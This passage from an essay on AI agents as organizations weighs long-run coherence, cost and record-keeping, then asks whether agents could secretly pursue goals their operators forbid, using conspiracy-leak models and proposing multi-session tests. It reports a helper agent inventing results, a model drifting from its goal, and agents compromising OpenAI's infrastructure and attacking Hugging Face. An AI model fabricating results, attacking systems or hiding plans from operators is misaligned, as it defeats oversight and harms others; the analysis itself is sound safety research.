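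Twelve weeks is a short time for a company, but longer examples of AI agents are lacking partly because agents that can work for days are too new for anyone to have watched them for three years. Operators also have good reasons to step in when an expensive project goes wrong. And even a small company has some supervision, since its customers can stop buying and its bank can refuse a loan. AI agents could get the same kind of correction. Still, the agents in Anthropic's shop and the AI Village had a fair amount of freedom, and people repeatedly had to rescue them. On current evidence, unsupervised human teams are much better than AI agents at staying on course.

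### What AI agents have that people lack

In other respects, AI agents are better suited to organizations than people are. A firm that loses its best engineer may need a year to replace her. An operator can replace an AI agent with an exact copy almost immediately, or run a hundred copies that all have the same skills from the start. The operator can also keep an old version and go back to it if a new one is worse. The disadvantage is that copies tend to make the same mistakes.

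AI agents' labour can also be cheap. In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, each Claude agent worked for about six days on less than $1,500 in model fees, not counting the rented processors. Low prices don't necessarily lead to low bills, because people may use more. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Its median researcher used more than $600 worth of agent time a day, and by October OpenAI put the figure at $2,400. But an organization that can start agents for a few hours at a time can afford extra reviewers, duplicated work and failed attempts that would be very expensive with human staff.

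AI agents can also keep much more complete records than people do. The alphaXiv agents kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the output files they came from. Few human research groups could trace all their numbers this way, and a member who joined years later would have to take many of them on trust.

An AI agent has no career to protect, so it lacks one of the reasons people have for hiding bad news. In the first alphaXiv laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempts to hide or misrepresent results to make the papers look better. The agents had started with more attractive claims and gave them up when the results were negative. Five times, a helper agent invented or misreported a result, and the main agent caught it each time.

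The same lack of personal interest may also be a disadvantage. A researcher whose job depended on getting a paper accepted would probably have used the seven hours that one Claude agent left unused. Training can still give agents without careers tendencies that lead them away from an assigned goal, as GPT-5 mini's preference for privacy did.

### Goals that people would forbid

These comparisons concern projects that somebody with authority wants done. The dictionary had a publisher's money, enforceable contracts and volunteers who could join because the project was public. But an agent pursuing a goal that its operators would forbid can't openly raise money, sue a supplier who fails to deliver or ask an outside expert to check its plan.

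AI agents would also find it harder to keep a plan secret. Human conspirators can keep a plan in their heads, but an AI agent that forgets everything between sessions has to leave written notes for its successor, and agents that work together have to exchange messages. The people who run the computers can read these notes and messages, so the records that make up for the agents' forgetfulness can also expose them.

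Human secrets become harder to keep as more people share them. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to calculate how quickly they come out. He assumed that a leak by any member exposes the whole conspiracy. If each of N members has a probability p of leaking in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does so is:

φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

He used this as the expected number of leaks per year. The chance that the secret is out after t years is then:

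L = 1 − e^(−φt)

Grimes estimated p from three secrets that came to light: the US National Security Agency's mass surveillance of internet users, the FBI's misleading forensic evidence, and the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left African-American men with syphilis untreated. He assumed that each secret was at least as likely as not to have come out by the time it did. For the surveillance programme, he counted the agency's entire staff of 30,000 over six years, which gives a p of about four in a million.

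With this value, 1,257 people could keep a secret for ten years with a 5% risk of exposure, but only 251 could keep one for fifty years with the same risk. For groups of this size, the risk depends mainly on the number of people multiplied by the number of years, and it reaches 5% when that product is about 12,500.

A later analysis of supposed plots about COVID-19, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, also found that plots involving more people would likely be exposed sooner. If only public health bodies were involved, the risk of exposure would take more than three years to pass 50%. It would take less than a year if researchers were also involved, and ten weeks if drug companies were as well.

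Hagen (2022) argues in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* that Grimes's assumptions can't support such conclusions. Grimes used three secrets that all came out, which probably makes p too high, because secrets that were kept can't be counted. He also counted everyone in the institutions involved, although far fewer people knew about the wrongdoing, which makes p too low. For the FBI case he counted only 500 people, and his estimate of p was 60 times higher. With that value, only about 21 people could keep a secret for ten years at a 5% risk of exposure, instead of 1,257.

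Hagen also doubts that a leak always ends a conspiracy, since people may not believe it. Exposure can come too late to matter if the conspirators needed secrecy only for a while. And members don't all have the same reasons to talk. *Suspicious conspiracy theories* takes up the philosopher Charles Pigden's idea that exposure is likely when a member would lose little and gain a lot by betraying the secret.

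The mathematics had faults too. In PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016), critics disputed the equations and the input values. The original paper implied that the chance that a secret had already come out could fall as conspirators died, which is impossible. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) replaced the formula, but the results for groups of constant size didn't change. Secrets are still plausibly harder to keep when more people know them and more time passes, but the exact numbers deserve little trust.

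Grimes's estimates would deserve even less confidence if applied to AI agents. Grimes treated each member as a separate risk of exposure, but copies of one model tend to react alike. If one copy would report a forbidden plan, many others probably would too, but if it wouldn't, a thousand more copies might add little to the risk. Grimes also left out discovery by outsiders, which may be the greater risk for AI agents because their operators can read what they write.

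But someone has to notice what the agents are doing in time to stop them. In July 2026, OpenAI shut down the service it used for training after discovering that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It was able to stop the agents, but only about a week after they had attacked Hugging Face.

The need for secrecy is also an obstacle only for projects that someone would stop. The Tuskegee study continued for 25 years after penicillin had made it indefensible. It was publicly funded, and its results appeared in medical journals. It lasted because the people who knew and could have stopped it didn't. Similarly, an AI agent that follows a harmful instruction from its owner, or pursues a badly chosen goal that its owner thinks is good, could have the same money, legal protection and open cooperation as any other project.

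The argument from human institutions is therefore strongest for goals that people approve, including harmful ones. If the operators would forbid the goal, a single agent's incoherence is more reassuring, because the agent has fewer ways to make up for it. How much more depends on whether people read the records, understand them and act on what they find.

### Testing more than one session

Testing a model in one session does not show the upper limit of what a system of many sessions can do. Someone who judged Claude by a single session would have concluded that it could not write the compiler it wrote over many sessions.

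A better test would run the same model on the same long project under three conditions: in one session, in a harness that people designed, and with only the tools and permissions to set up its own harness. Comparing the first two results would show how much the human-designed harness helps. Comparing the last two would show how well the model can build its own, which is the part of the argument with the least evidence. Testers could use a harmless goal and an isolated computer system.

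They would also need to record every human intervention, as Kirgis and colleagues did, so that nobody mistakes a person's judgement for the system's. A system's failure would not be conclusive, because it might have succeeded with a better harness. Two thirds of the collaborators who made predictions for Kirgis and colleagues thought that the harness's limits might explain a failed run.

Experts can need days to grade a single result from a long test, which is why Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers. Their work is part of CRUX, which *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* introduces as an attempt to run such tests regularly. Shorter tests will remain useful because they are quicker to grade and easier to repeat. But a developer who reports that a model can't keep to a goal for more than a day should also state how many sessions the model had, what records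 it could keep and how often people corrected it.
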